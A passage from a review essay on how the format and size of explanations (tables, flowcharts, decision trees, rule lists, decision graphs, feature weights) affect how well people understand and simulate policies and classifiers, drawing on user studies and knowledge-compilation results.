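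That is hard to reconcile with Mayer's experiment, in which the table did best, by a wider margin on complex questions. The results may differ because the two experiments asked people to do different things. Neither experiment supports a general ranking of tables and flowcharts. Comparing simple problems with complex ones also can't test for the hump described earlier.

### Instructions for people with a job to do

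Boekelder and Steehouder (1998), in *Selecting and switching*, tested five formats for control panel instructions: a flowchart, a logical tree, a yes/no tree, a decision table and a list. People had to look at the panel's settings and press the right one of eight buttons. They made more errors with the table, and they took longer with the table and the list than with the three diagrams.

This experiment is the closest later repeat of Wright and Reid's comparison between flowcharts and tables, and the table again led to more errors. One likely reason is that users have to keep looking back and forth between the page and the panel. With a tree, they can read one question, check one setting and return to the branch they left. A table row combines several settings, so they have to remember more of them or look back more often. Users always chose among eight buttons, so the experiment can't show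 what would happen with 80.

Richard Kammann compared flowcharts with ordinary paragraphs in 1975, using instructions for making telephone calls. People understood the flowcharts better. He ran a field trial as well as laboratory tests, which is rare in this literature.

Passera's own experiment also used a real document, the standard contract terms that Finnish public bodies use when they buy services. The civil servants who work with those terms often misunderstood them. The original was 20 pages of prose. Passera and a team that included legal experts turned it into a guide with 23 diagrams (flowcharts, timelines, and tables that set the buyer's duties beside the supplier's). The guide broke the original wording into smaller pieces but otherwise kept it, and the legal experts checked that the content was the same.

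Passera had 72 people who worked in public procurement answer five questions with the guide and five with the original, and varied which came first. They were faster and more accurate with the guide. Her test statistics imply an average gain of about 0.73 standard deviations in speed and 0.50 in accuracy, where the standard deviation is that of the difference between a person's two scores. These effects are moderate, and useful for people who settle disputes with suppliers.

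Passera found no expertise reversal. Both newcomers and experienced staff benefited, even though some of the experienced staff said they knew the original almost by heart. Extra reading time can't explain the gain, because the civil servants understood more in less time. Passera notes that in an earlier study of software licences, pictures made people read for longer, and their better understanding seemed to come from the extra time.

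The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the diagrams, because the guide also brought together related clauses that were on different pages of the original. If Larkin and Simon are right, that alone should save readers a lot of searching, and a reorganised prose version, which Passera didn't test, might have done nearly as well. She had also designed the guide around the questions she expected civil servants to ask, such as who is responsible for a problem and what they can do about it. The two sets of questions were about equally hard, so the experiment can't show whether diagrams help more when the terms get more complicated.

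### Puzzles and computer programs

People who follow instructions usually know the facts of the case, but reasoning is harder when the facts are uncertain. Suppose the robot is charging or the dock is busy, or both. Suppose also that the dock is busy or the lift is broken, or both. These two statements form a *double disjunction*. Three facts that may each be true or false make eight combinations, and five of them fit both statements. If the dock isn't busy, the robot must be charging and the lift must be broken, but few people see this at once.

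In *How Diagrams Can Improve Reasoning* (1993), Malcolm Bauer and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people double disjunctions, either in words or as diagrams, and found that diagrams helped. Passera cites their explanation that a diagram works as external memory. That makes sense, because the reader has to keep track of five possibilities, the top of Cowan's range of three to five chunks, before comparing them. Forward simulation doesn't require holding several possibilities in mind, so a diagram could help with it much less.

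Research on programming is less favourable to diagrams. Thomas Green and Marian Petre studied LabVIEW, a programming language in which people connect boxes with wires instead of writing lines of code. In their 1992 paper, they reported that readers took longer with the visual versions of conditional programs than with the text versions. Larkin and Simon's account allows for this. Wires show what connects to what, but if readers have to follow them back and forth across the screen, the next fact they need isn't nearby.

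The content of an explanation can also matter more than its format. In Shneiderman's *Control Flow and Data Structure Documentation*, people answered questions about a 223-line program that managed five lists of items. Some had documentation on the order in which the program did things, and others on how it stored its data. Each kind came in text and graphic form. The documentation on data helped more in either form. Similarly, explaining what the battery sensor measures might help people understand the robot's policy more than redrawing the tree would.

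People may also leave things out when they draw diagrams. In *Flowcharts vs. Program Design Languages* (1978), software designers produced better designs with a structured text notation than with flowcharts. The text designs had more detail about the procedure, while the flowcharts had more abbreviations and other space-saving measures. The experiment tested writing designs, not reading them. Still, a flowchart box holds only a few words, so the person drawing it might omit a qualification that would fit in a sentence.

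### Does the format have to fit the question?

One explanation for these mixed results is that each format makes some questions easier and others harder. David Gilmore and Thomas Green tested this in *Comprehension and Recall of Miniature Programs* (1984), using programs that either set out steps in order or described which conditions led to which results. They predicted that the first kind would suit questions about what happens next, and the second kind questions about when something happens. In *Cognitive Fit* (1991), Iris Vessey similarly argues that graphs suit questions about patterns, such as whether sales are rising, and tables suit questions about exact values, such as sales in March.

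The same argument applies to policies. Suppose the robot has a bigger policy with four yes-or-no conditions, which make 16 possible situations, and it charges in three of them. The policy could be shown as a balanced tree with 16 end points, or as a table with 16 rows grouped under four headings, one for each of the robot's actions. Suppose also that a reader searching the table reads each row from left to right and moves on to the next row at the first condition that doesn't match. The numbers below count how many items the reader has to look at.

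| Question | Tree | Table grouped by action |
|---|---|---|
| What will the robot do in this situation? | 4 | 17 on average |
| In which situations does the robot charge? | 28 | at most 16 |

With the tree, the reader answers the first question by going through four tests. To answer the second, they have to check all 16 end points, then trace four conditions back from each of the three that end in charging. The table groups those three rows under one heading, so the second question is easy. But a reader with one situation in mind doesn't know which heading to look under and has to check row after row. Sorting the rows by condition instead would make the first question easier and the second harder.

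This could explain why tables did well in Mayer's experiment and badly in Boekelder and Steehouder's. Choosing a button from the settings on a panel is like the first question, which suits a tree. Mayer's complex questions may have required people to compare several possible outcomes, which suits a table. It would also explain why the contract guide worked so well, since Passera designed it for a particular set of questions.

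But a researcher can easily produce an explanation like this after the fact, by deciding that the questions suited tables if the table did well and didn't if it did badly. De Jong made the same complaint about germane load. To test the idea, a researcher has to classify the questions beforehand and predict that the better format will differ between the two kinds, as Gilmore and Green did.

Green and Petre's results count against the strongest version of the idea. They asked people to work forwards from the inputs to the result and backwards from the result to the inputs, and people were slower with the visual programs in both directions. Some notations are evidently so slow to trace that they do worse whichever question is asked. Practice also changed which format was better in Holland and Rose's study, so a format has to fit what the reader has learned to do as well as the question.

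The search and working-memory explanations also differ in what they predict for larger policies. With eight yes-or-no conditions instead of four, there are 256 situations. To find out what the robot will do in one of them, a reader of the tree needs 8 tests, while a reader of the table grouped by action has to look at 259 items on average. The difference between the formats grows from 13 items to 251, although the reader never has to think about more than one condition at a time. If search is the explanation, a format that doesn't fit the question should get steadily worse as the policy grows. Readers should first take longer, then make errors when they lose their place or stop looking.

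## Can the same logic be short in one format and huge in another?

The tree and the table in the last example had the same number of entries and differed only in how quickly a reader could find the right one. But a different policy may take eleven lines in one format and more than two thousand in another, even though both lead to the same action in every situation.

### An alarm with paired sensors

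Suppose the warehouse has an alarm with *n* pairs of sensors, and the alarm sounds if both sensors in any pair fire. With two pairs, the rule list is:

1. If A1 and B1 fire, sound.
2. Otherwise, if A2 and B2 fire, sound.
3. Otherwise, stay silent.

Each extra pair adds one line, so *n* pairs take *n* rules and a default. The decision tree for two pairs is already longer:

```
A1 fires?
├─ no:  A2 fires?
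│       ├─ no:  SILENT
│       └─ yes: B2 fires?
│               ├─ no:  SILENT
│               └─ yes: SOUND
└─ yes: B1 fires?
        ├─ yes: SOUND
        └─ no:  A2 fires?
                ├─ no:  SILENT
                └─ yes: B2 fires?
                        ├─ no:  SILENT
                        └─ yes: SOUND
```

The tests for the second pair appear twice because a reader can need them both when A1 doesn't fire and when A1 fires but B1 doesn't. Each added pair doubles the number of end points and adds one more, giving 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^(n+1) − 1 for *n* pairs.

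Reordering the tests doesn't help. There are 2^n situations in which exactly one sensor in each pair fires, and the alarm is silent in all of them. Any two of these situations differ in at least one pair, where A fires in one and B fires in the other. If both situations led to the same end point, the path to it couldn't test either sensor in that pair. Both sensors could then fire and the path would still end in "silent", which would be wrong. Each situation therefore needs its own end point, which requires at least 2^n end points. A full count shows that the minimum is 2^(n+1) − 1.

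A decision graph avoids the repetition because paths can rejoin. For two pairs it has four tests:

| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| A1 fires? | go to B1 | go to A2 |
| B1 fires? | SOUND | go to A2 |
| A2 fires? | go to B2 | SILENT |
| B2 fires? | SOUND | SILENT |

The graph has 2*n* tests for *n* pairs, but only if it tests the two sensors in each pair together. Suppose it tests all the A sensors first and then all the B sensors. When the reader reaches B1, which B sensors matter depends on which A sensors fired. The only record of that is the reader's place in the graph, so the graph needs a separate place for each of the 2^n combinations of A results. It then has 2^(n+1) − 2 tests, exactly as many as the best tree.

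| Pairs | Rules, with default | End points in the tree | Tests in the graph, pairs together | Tests in the graph, all A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 15 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 63 | 10 | 62 |
| 10 | 11 | 2,047 | 20 | 2,046 |

The rule list is short because it has a default. Without one, the designer would also have to write rules for when the alarm stays silent, and each of those rules would have to name one silent sensor from every pair. Ten pairs would require 1,024 such rules. In *A Knowledge Compilation Map*, Darwiche and Marquis (2002) prove the same result for the mirror image of this alarm, a formula that requires at least one of the two variables in each pair to be true.

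Trees have this problem in general, because every end point marked "sound" amounts to a rule for sounding and every end point marked "silent" to a rule for silence. For yes-or-no decisions, *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas* (2020) states that the smallest tree has at least as many end points as there are rules in the shortest set for "yes" and the shortest set for "no" combined. A rule list needs only the shorter of those two sets and a default.

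### An odd number of sensors

Now suppose the alarm has *n* single sensors and sounds if an odd number of them fire. Changing any one sensor changes whether the alarm sounds, so each rule that sounds it has to mention all *n* sensors and covers only one situation. Half of the 2^n situations set off the alarm, so the designer needs 2^(n−1) rules and a default. Letting earlier rules override later ones doesn't prevent exponential growth. In a tree, every path has to test every sensor, so there are 2^n end points.

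The decision graph stays small because a reader only has to know whether the count so far is even or odd. It has one test for the first sensor and two for each of the others, one for an even count and one for an odd count, which makes 2*n* − 1 tests. With ten sensors, the same logic takes 512 rules of ten conditions each, a decision tree with 1,024 end points, or a decision graph with 19 tests.

Prose can state the rule in one sentence for any number of sensors because English has the word "odd". A formula can be just as short if its notation has a symbol for "exclusive or". So part of a format's apparent advantage comes from its vocabulary, and naming a useful concept can shorten explanations in other formats too.

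Rules can also be much shorter than graphs, so neither format is shorter for every policy. Darwiche and Marquis cite a function that detects a special kind of fully linked group in a network of *n* points. The number of rules grows only as *n*³, but decision graphs that test each link at most once per path grow exponentially.

### Succinctness and the knowledge compilation map

Darwiche and Marquis define such comparisons formally. Format A is at least as *succinct* as format B if there is a fixed polynomial *p* such that anything of size *s* in B has an equivalent of size at most *p*(*s*) in A. The definition requires only that this equivalent exists, however long it takes to find.

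By this definition, rule sets and ordered decision graphs are incomparable, since each is sometimes exponentially longer than the other. The definition is also coarse, because it would count two formats as equally succinct even if one always took the square of the number of lines the other took, although most people would much rather read 30 lines than 900.

Darwiche and Marquis's *knowledge compilation map* compares more than a dozen logical formats by how succinct they are and which questions a computer can answer quickly from each. They call these questions *tractable queries*, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the representation. For the other questions in the table below, no quick method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The rule set here lists only the conditions for sounding the alarm, which is silent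 otherwise.

| Question | Rule set | Ordered decision graph |
|---|---|---|
| Can the alarm ever sound? | quick | quick |
| Whenever it sounds, is the power on? | quick | quick |
| Whenever there is smoke, does it sound? | hard | quick |
| In how many situations does it sound? | hard | quick |

The two middle questions look alike but require different work. To check that the power is on whenever the alarm sounds, a reader can take one rule at a time and see whether it requires power. Smoke is harder. Suppose the alarm has these three rules:

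- If there is smoke and the door is open, sound.
- If there is smoke, the door is closed and the fan is on, sound.
- If there is smoke and the fan is off, sound.

The alarm always sounds when there is smoke, but no single rule shows that. The reader has to combine all three rules and confirm that together they cover every situation with smoke. In cognitive load theory, this question about smoke has high element interactivity, while the question about power has low element interactivity. Someone validating a safety rule may well need to answer both kinds of question.

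*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) examines nine questions people might ask about a classifier. One is what smallest change to a case would alter the decision, much like counterfactual simulation. Another is whether raising an applicant's income could ever turn an approved loan into a refusal. All nine are tractable for decision trees, and none is for rule sets or rule lists. Rule sets do worse here than in the table, partly because Audemard and colleagues require quick answers about both outcomes. With a rule set, it is easy to find a situation that sets off the alarm but can be hard to find one that doesn't.

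So questions may be harder to answer from a short explanation than from a long one. But this result favors trees, because it measures time relative to the size of the representation. A method that visits each end point once counts as fast even if the tree has 2,047 end points and the rule list has 11 lines.

The hardness results also describe the worst case. Counting the situations that set off an alarm is hard for rule sets in general, but not for the paired alarm. Each pair has four possible states, three of which don't set off the alarm, so with ten pairs the alarm is silent in 3^10 = 59,049 of the 4^10 = 1,048,576 situations. This count is easy because no two rules share a sensor, and counting gets harder when many rules overlap.

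### Letting a computer answer the questions

Darwiche and Marquis distinguish formats that people can read and write with some ease from formats designed for a computer to query. They note that the most powerful query formats are unsuitable for people to interpret directly. A designer can use both, showing readers a short list of rules and keeping an equivalent decision graph for the computer. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes a similar approach for machine learning, in which researchers translate a trained classifier into a logical circuit with the same behaviour and then query the circuit.

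*Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) shows how to get a short reason for one decision from several of these formats, including ordered decision graphs. The procedure starts with every fact about the case. It removes each fact in turn and puts it back if the rest no longer guarantee the same decision. After one pass, none of the remaining facts can be removed without losing that guarantee. If both sensors in the third pair fire and no other pair is complete, the procedure returns just those two sensors.

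Other formats are more compact than ordered decision graphs and still easy to query, but they have limits too. *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs* (2016) proves that graphs that branch on whole formulas instead of single conditions can be exponentially smaller than ordered decision graphs. Its author, Simone Bova, still describes the trade-off between compactness and ease of querying as unavoidable. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) shows that some short lists of requirements become exponentially long even in one of the most succinct of these formats.

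### Tests that don't affect the decision

A path through a decision tree often includes tests that aren't needed to explain the decision. On one path in the tree for ten pairs, A1 fires and B1 doesn't, A2 fires and B2 doesn't, and so on until A10 and B10 both fire. That path has 20 tests, but the last two are enough to explain why the alarm sounds.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some functions, every decision tree has a path with redundant tests. One example is an alarm that sounds if any of *m* sensors fires. A tree must keep testing sensors until one fires or none are left. Every tree for this alarm therefore has a path with *m* tests on which the last result alone would justify sounding the alarm.

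Their clearest practical example is a published tree that predicts from a noughts-and-crosses board whether X has won. An algorithm designed to produce small, accurate trees learned this one, which has seven tests and eight end points. On one path, X doesn't hold the centre, the top-left corner or the bottom-left corner, but does hold the bottom-right and top-right corners. The last two facts are enough for the prediction, so the other three tests on the path are redundant.

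The tree has eight paths, but its logic fits in one sentence: it predicts a win if X holds either the centre or at least one corner on each diagonal. The same logic takes five separate rules, or a decision graph with five tests. The sentence is the easiest of these to remember, and it makes the tree's weakness obvious, since X can hold the centre and lose.

Izza and colleagues found redundancy in 55% to 75% of the paths in published trees of this kind. In trees they trained themselves, the share of redundant paths ranged from zero on a handwriting dataset to 86% on one about cars. They conclude that decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations.

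That condition is doubtful, because the redundant tests lead the reader to the one end point that fits the case. A computer can remove them quickly, but the shortened paths are then overlapping rules, and the reader has to search for one that applies. The full path may be just as good for forward simulation. The extra tests are more of a problem when someone asks why the alarm sounded, because that person might conclude that B1's silence contributed.

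### How different are the sizes in practice?

The two alarms are extreme cases. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) measured how much size differs between formats, using policies for controlling physical systems and other standard test problems. They drew each policy as a decision tree, a decision graph with the same kind of tests, and a decision graph that tests the individual binary digits of each number.

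On average, the trees had 73% fewer tests than the graphs of binary digits, and the other graphs had 77% fewer. Merging identical subtrees therefore saved only about 15% over the trees, and these other graphs were larger than the trees in half of the cases. A tree can use a different order of tests in each branch, but these graphs must use the same order throughout, which can cancel out the benefit of merging.

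The choice of tests made much more difference. A reader can check whether the temperature is at most 19 in one step, but the same check takes at least five steps with binary digits, which also mean little to most people.

Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues argue that smaller diagrams are easier to understand, but they didn't test this on readers. The next section covers the results of Booth and colleagues, who tested several logical forms on people.

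### Why a shorter format may not be easier

The extra length of a tree hardly affects forward simulation. With ten pairs, a reader of the tree follows one path of at most 20 tests, and a reader of the rule list checks at most ten lines of two sensors each, also 20 checks. But someone validating the whole tree will meet the tests for the tenth pair 512 times. They can check one copy and skip the others, but only after confirming that the copies are identical.

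A small graph can also take a lot of work to check. The odd-number alarm with ten sensors has only 19 tests, but 1,024 paths run through them. A reader who checks every path gains nothing from the graph's small size. But a reader who realises that one column of tests means "even so far" and the other means "odd so far" needs to check each test only once. Some readers will notice this and others won't, and we can't predict which from the number of tests.

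Some policies are also long in every format. With 20 yes-or-no conditions there are about a million situations, and a policy can assign either of two actions to each. That allows 2^1,048,576 different policies. There are far fewer short texts, so with an alphabet of 64 characters, almost all of these policies need a description of more than 174,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 English words. This is true of prose, formulas, graphs and any other fixed notation.

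People rarely write policies that resemble a random choice from this set, because they write rules for reasons they can state. A policy that a neural network has learned may have less structure. If it has no short equivalent, changing the format won't produce one, and the designer has to choose between a long explanation and an approximate one.

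## Does format or size matter more when people read learned classification rules?

Experiments with small classifiers give the most direct evidence. A typical classifier uses perhaps ten rules to decide whether a bank should grant a loan or whether a mushroom is safe to eat. Some researchers compared formats, while others kept one format and made the rules longer. Longer rules nearly always slowed readers down but seldom made them less accurate. The effects of format were less consistent, although some were just as large as those of length.

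### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules and *oblique rules*. An oblique rule tests a combination of attributes, such as whether an applicant's income is more than twice their debts. People were significantly faster, more accurate and more confident with the tables, and voted them the easiest format to use.

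*What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) points out that the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked whether a statement was consistent with a classifier, and judged whether two classifiers were equivalent. The tables were *single-hit*, meaning that exactly one entry applies to each case, so a reader who finds a matching entry can stop looking. The equivalence task may also have suited tables, because two tables can list the same cases in the same order, while two equivalent trees may test the conditions in different orders and look very different.

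Other researchers have found trees easier than rules. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, cite two such studies and note that their measures and kinds of participants differed from those of Huysmans. In one, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) showed 50 students pairs of classifiers and asked which was more understandable, but did not test whether the students could use either. The trees and rules also came from different learning algorithms, so they probably contained different logic.

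Layout can matter even within one format. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) designed alternatives to the usual text list of rules and tested them on readers. Some design choices strongly affected how efficiently people read the rules but barely affected their accuracy.

### Decision trees and weights

Another common way to explain a classifier is to give each attribute a *weight*. The reader multiplies each attribute's value by its weight, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is above or below zero. Suppose a wine scores 10 for alcohol and 3 for acidity, and the weights are +2 and −5. The total is 20 − 15 = 5, so the wine is classified as positive.

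Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether rules or weights help more, so Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran a large comparison. They trained one neural network to classify wines as high or low quality and another to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, each from six attributes. They fitted a tree and a set of weights to each network. One group of the 340 participants saw the tree, another saw the weights, and a third saw one or the other at random on each trial. Everyone did 40 trials of forward simulation and 40 of counterfactual simulation. Participants could see the explanation on some trials and had to remember it on others.

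With mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted the network's answer correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. With wine, the researchers found a clear difference in predictive accuracy only when people worked from memory, and people who had seen the weights did better, by 72.3% to 63.9%.

Hiding the tree reduced accuracy to 63.9% on both datasets, from 78.7% for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. So the tree was harder to use from memory, which matters only if people study an explanation once and then work without it.

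People made many mistakes even with the tree in view, though no path in these trees had more than three tests. The researchers chose cases so that each explanation matched the network 90% of the time, so a perfect reader would score 90%. If readers' errors were independent of the tree's errors, scores of 78.7% and 74.8% imply that they applied the tree correctly in about 86% and 81% of trials, respectively.

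Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did well with mushrooms because it was slightly smaller than the wine tree, with two fewer end points, and because the mushroom data were less linear. For example, if height made narrow mushrooms safer but wide ones more dangerous, no single weight for height could express that. However, the tree and the weights matched the network equally often on the cases people saw, so nonlinearity can't have hurt the weights just by making them less faithful.

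In counterfactual simulation, people given the weights succeeded more often than people given the tree with wine (43.6% against 26.8%), but the two groups didn't differ significantly with mushrooms. An answer counted as a success only if it changed the network's decision. Suppose the tree tests whether alcohol is above 11, but for this wine the network changes its decision at 11.8. A reader who raises alcohol to 11.1 has used the tree correctly and still fails. People with the tree made more cautious changes than people with the weights, and the researchers' simulations suggest that bigger changes would have succeeded more often. Part of the tree's disadvantage therefore probably came from low fidelity near its thresholds, which was possible despite the 90% match on the original cases.

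### Why trees may be harder to remember

To explain these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person using an explanation. They based its strategies on 24 students who thought aloud while using trees and weights. With weights, some students did rough sums. Others ignored the numbers and went by which attributes were high and which way each one pushed the decision. With trees, students followed the path from the top. When they couldn't see the tree, they sometimes forgot an attribute or used the wrong threshold.

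CoXAM stores what the reader has learned as chunks and gives each one a strength. Each past use of a chunk contributes 1/√*t*, where *t* is the time since that use. The strength is the logarithm of the sum of these contributions, minus a penalty if the chunk doesn't match what the reader is trying to recall, plus random noise. If the strength is below a threshold, the reader can't recall the chunk.

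A weight takes up one chunk, while a test in a tree needs separate chunks for the attribute, the threshold and the branch to follow. Recalling a path with three tests and its final label therefore takes about ten retrievals, compared with six for six weights. If each retrieval succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, a reader would recall the whole path 60% of the time and all six weights 74% of the time. Forgetting is also worse with a tree, because a reader who forgets a test doesn't know where to go next, while one who forgets a small weight may still get a total with the same sign.

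The model chooses among strategies by weighing expected accuracy against time. Its accuracy was typically within 1.8 percentage points of people's average accuracy in forward simulation, and within 5.5 in counterfactual simulation. This match is weaker evidence for the mechanism than it seems, because the researchers adjusted three parameters to fit each participant. Researchers also can't use the model to determine whether a tree is easier than a rule list with the same logic, because they must first convert rule lists and decision sets to one standard logical form, which removes the differences in layout.

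The experiment doesn't strictly compare formats either, because a tree and a set of weights are different approximations of the network and will disagree about some cases. It does show that the kind of logic in an explanation can change accuracy by 13 percentage points, and that the better kind depends on the data and on whether people can see the explanation.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also varied size, with trees two or three tests deep and either three or six weights. Size had no significant effect. But adding one test to a path is a small change, and the 12 groups of participants averaged 28 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

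### How length and new concepts slow readers down

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues studied size more systematically, using decision sets. They chose this format partly because Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec had found that people described parts of a classifier's behaviour faster and more accurately from decision sets than from rule lists. Lage's team ran six experiments, three about an alien's meals and three about its medicines. Using an alien kept participants from relying on what they already knew about food or drugs. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time participants took to answer correctly.

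| Change to the decision set | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each outcome | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the relevant conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Defining concepts separately instead of within the rules | 7.9 | 13.0 |

Of the measures of complexity, new concepts had the most reliable effect. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Some learning algorithms are designed to prevent rules from overlapping, which Lage and colleagues equate with reducing repetition. Their results suggest that limiting length and new concepts would help readers more.

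None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the task did. In the experiments on length, switching from forward to counterfactual simulation reduced the odds of a correct answer by 76% with medicines and 82% with meals. Someone who gets 90% of forward questions right would then get between 62% and 69% of counterfactual questions right.

The last row of the table compares two formats for the same logic. In the robot's policy, a designer could define "free" in a separate list or write out its conditions in each rule. Separate definitions slowed people down as much as eight to eleven extra lines would, although Lage and colleagues had expected them to help by shortening the rules.

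One likely reason is the extra mental effort of looking up each definition. The participants saw each new concept only briefly, so they had little chance to learn it as a single chunk. Names might still help if readers already know them or if the rules use them often, and Lage and colleagues recommend testing both cases.

### A big tree can have easy questions

Piltaver and colleagues tested trees with 3 to 11 end points that classified animals. They asked 69 people up to 98 questions each, varying one property at a time to measure its effect. The strongest effect came from *question depth*, the depth of the deepest end point needed to answer. In the simplest task, classifying an animal, people took significantly longer on deeper questions in 13 of 18 comparisons.

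The number of end points had a weaker effect, and only when the question wasn't trivial. If an answer is near the top, a reader can ignore most of the tree. A designer can therefore help readers by putting the most common or most important cases near the top, even if the tree ends up no smaller.

Total size mattered relatively more in tasks that required a wider search. In one, people checked a statement about a whole class of animals, such as "all amphibians in the tree have a backbone." In another, they had to find a class's unusual property, such as that a few birds don't fly. The table shows how accurate people were.

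| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check a statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Say what would have to change to put an animal in another class | 87.7% |
| Discover an unusual property of a class | 72.8% |

Accuracy hardly varied with size in any of the tasks. In the classification task nearly everyone was right, so accuracy had almost no room to vary. Experience mattered more in the difficult tasks. Data-mining experts answered 89% of the discovery questions correctly, compared with 64% for students, but the two groups did equally well at checking statements.

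People were also slower and less accurate when they had to verify a negative statement, and this effect was bigger than the effects of question depth or the number of end points. A policy's author can often avoid negation by writing "the aisle is clear" instead of "the aisle is not blocked", which changes neither the logic nor the number of rules.

### When longer paths did reduce accuracy

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found the clearest link between size and mistakes. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried. Everyone used a decision tree, a logistic regression (a model based on weights) and a small neural network. For the last two, they followed a worksheet that broke the arithmetic into steps.

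The researchers measured size by counting the operations a computer performs to reach an answer. At each test in a decision tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether it has reached an end point, and compares the value with a threshold. In their example, a path with 5 tests takes 17 operations and a path with 10 tests takes 32.

As the number of operations rose, people took longer with every kind of model, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. That drop differs from the results of Lage and Piltaver, whose readers stayed accurate by taking longer. One possible reason is that small errors add up along a path, as they do across branches in validation. Piltaver's deepest questions involved seven tests about familiar animals, and many respondents were specialists, while the people in Slack's experiment compared meaningless numbers called *a* and *b*.

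Slack and colleagues also compared the three kinds of model. Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the third.

| Model | Original case | Slightly changed case | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The training data were simple enough that all three kinds of model could classify every test case correctly, so this comparison isolates format better than the comparison of trees and weights for wine. But the models required different numbers of operations, and the ranges for logistic regression and neural networks didn't overlap, so we can't tell whether the networks were harder because of their form or their size. Slack and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that people consistently failed with the largest networks, which required more than 100 operations. Some people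 spent over half an hour on one of them.

People given trees did as well on the changed case as on the original. This was an easier kind of counterfactual question than Bin Rawshan's because the researchers specified the change.

### The same logic in eight forms

None of the studies of size shows what happens when the logic stays the same but its form changes. Booth and her colleagues tested this with short descriptions of when an agent takes an action. They used eight versions, drawn from the knowledge compilation map, and showed them all as indented text. As an illustration, suppose the warehouse robot sounds its horn in a busy aisle if it is carrying a load or reversing. Here are four equivalent versions:

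| Form | When the robot sounds its horn |
|---|---|
| List of alternatives | The aisle is busy and the robot has a load, or the aisle is busy and the robot is reversing. |
| List of requirements | The aisle is busy, and the robot has a load or is reversing. |
| One decision at a time | The robot has a load and the aisle is busy, or it has no load, the aisle is busy and it is reversing. |
| Negated group | The aisle is busy, and these are not both true: the robot has no load; the robot is not reversing. |

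The researchers recruited 25 people at MIT, who each answered 60 questions about whether an agent would act in a given situation. The agents drove on a highway, sorted patients in an emergency, or played chopsticks, a game in which players tap each other's hands and add up fingers. The researchers made some agents behave badly so that people couldn't answer from common sense.

People were right 92.6% of the time and took 32.5 seconds on average. The next table shows which properties had a statistically significant effect. "Weak" marks results with p-values between 0.025 and 0.05.

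| Property | Accuracy | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (driving, triage or chopsticks) | yes | yes | yes |
| Size of the formula | no | yes | yes |
| Negated groups | weak | no | no |
| Written as a list of alternatives | no | no | no |
| Written as a list of requirements | no | no | no |
| One decision at a time | no | weak | no |
| Joined parts share no conditions | no | no | weak |

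Booth and colleagues found no measurable advantage to writing a formula as a list of alternatives, although many researchers assume this is the natural form for people to read and some build systems that present explanations this way. Forms that are easier for a computer to query were not clearly easier or harder for people. Participants said that a version with four layers of nesting was "tedious but easy to follow".

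The weak results could be due to chance, because the researchers ran 24 tests (eight properties against three measures), and at a threshold of 0.05 about one in 20 will look significant by chance. The effect of negation is more believable than the other two because 23 of the 25 participants named "none of" as a particularly difficult phrase, and Piltaver's respondents had trouble with negation too. The experiment found no effect of form on accuracy, but this isn't conclusive because participants gave only about 110 wrong answers across the eight forms.

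The subject matter had the broadest effect, though it is separate from both format and the amount of logic. Before readers can combine conditions, they have to decide whether each one is true. In driving, that can mean seeing whether a car is on the left, while in chopsticks it can mean adding fingers and keeping track of whose left hand is whose. Seventeen participants called chopsticks the hardest. So two policies with identical trees may differ a lot in difficulty if one tests "battery low" and the other tests a quantity the reader has to work out.

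The statistical analysis estimates the effect of form among formulas of equal size. A designer can't separate the two this way, because rewriting a formula in another form often makes it longer, sometimes exponentially so. Booth and colleagues had planned to test two more forms but dropped them because the formulas were so long that people in the pilot studies were unwilling to work through them.

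### Format and size on the same scale

In Lage's experiments, moving definitions out of the rules added as much time as roughly doubling the length of a ten-line decision set. Piltaver and colleagues' study allows a similar comparison. It asked people to rate pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant that both were equally easy to understand. People preferred a drawn tree to plain text by 2.31, a tree with 4 end points to one with 10 by 1.92, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54.

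So readers thought that drawing the tree helped slightly more than removing over half of its end points. But these are opinions rather than test scores, and the respondents had just answered dozens of questions using the style of drawing they later preferred. The researchers mention this as a possible bias.

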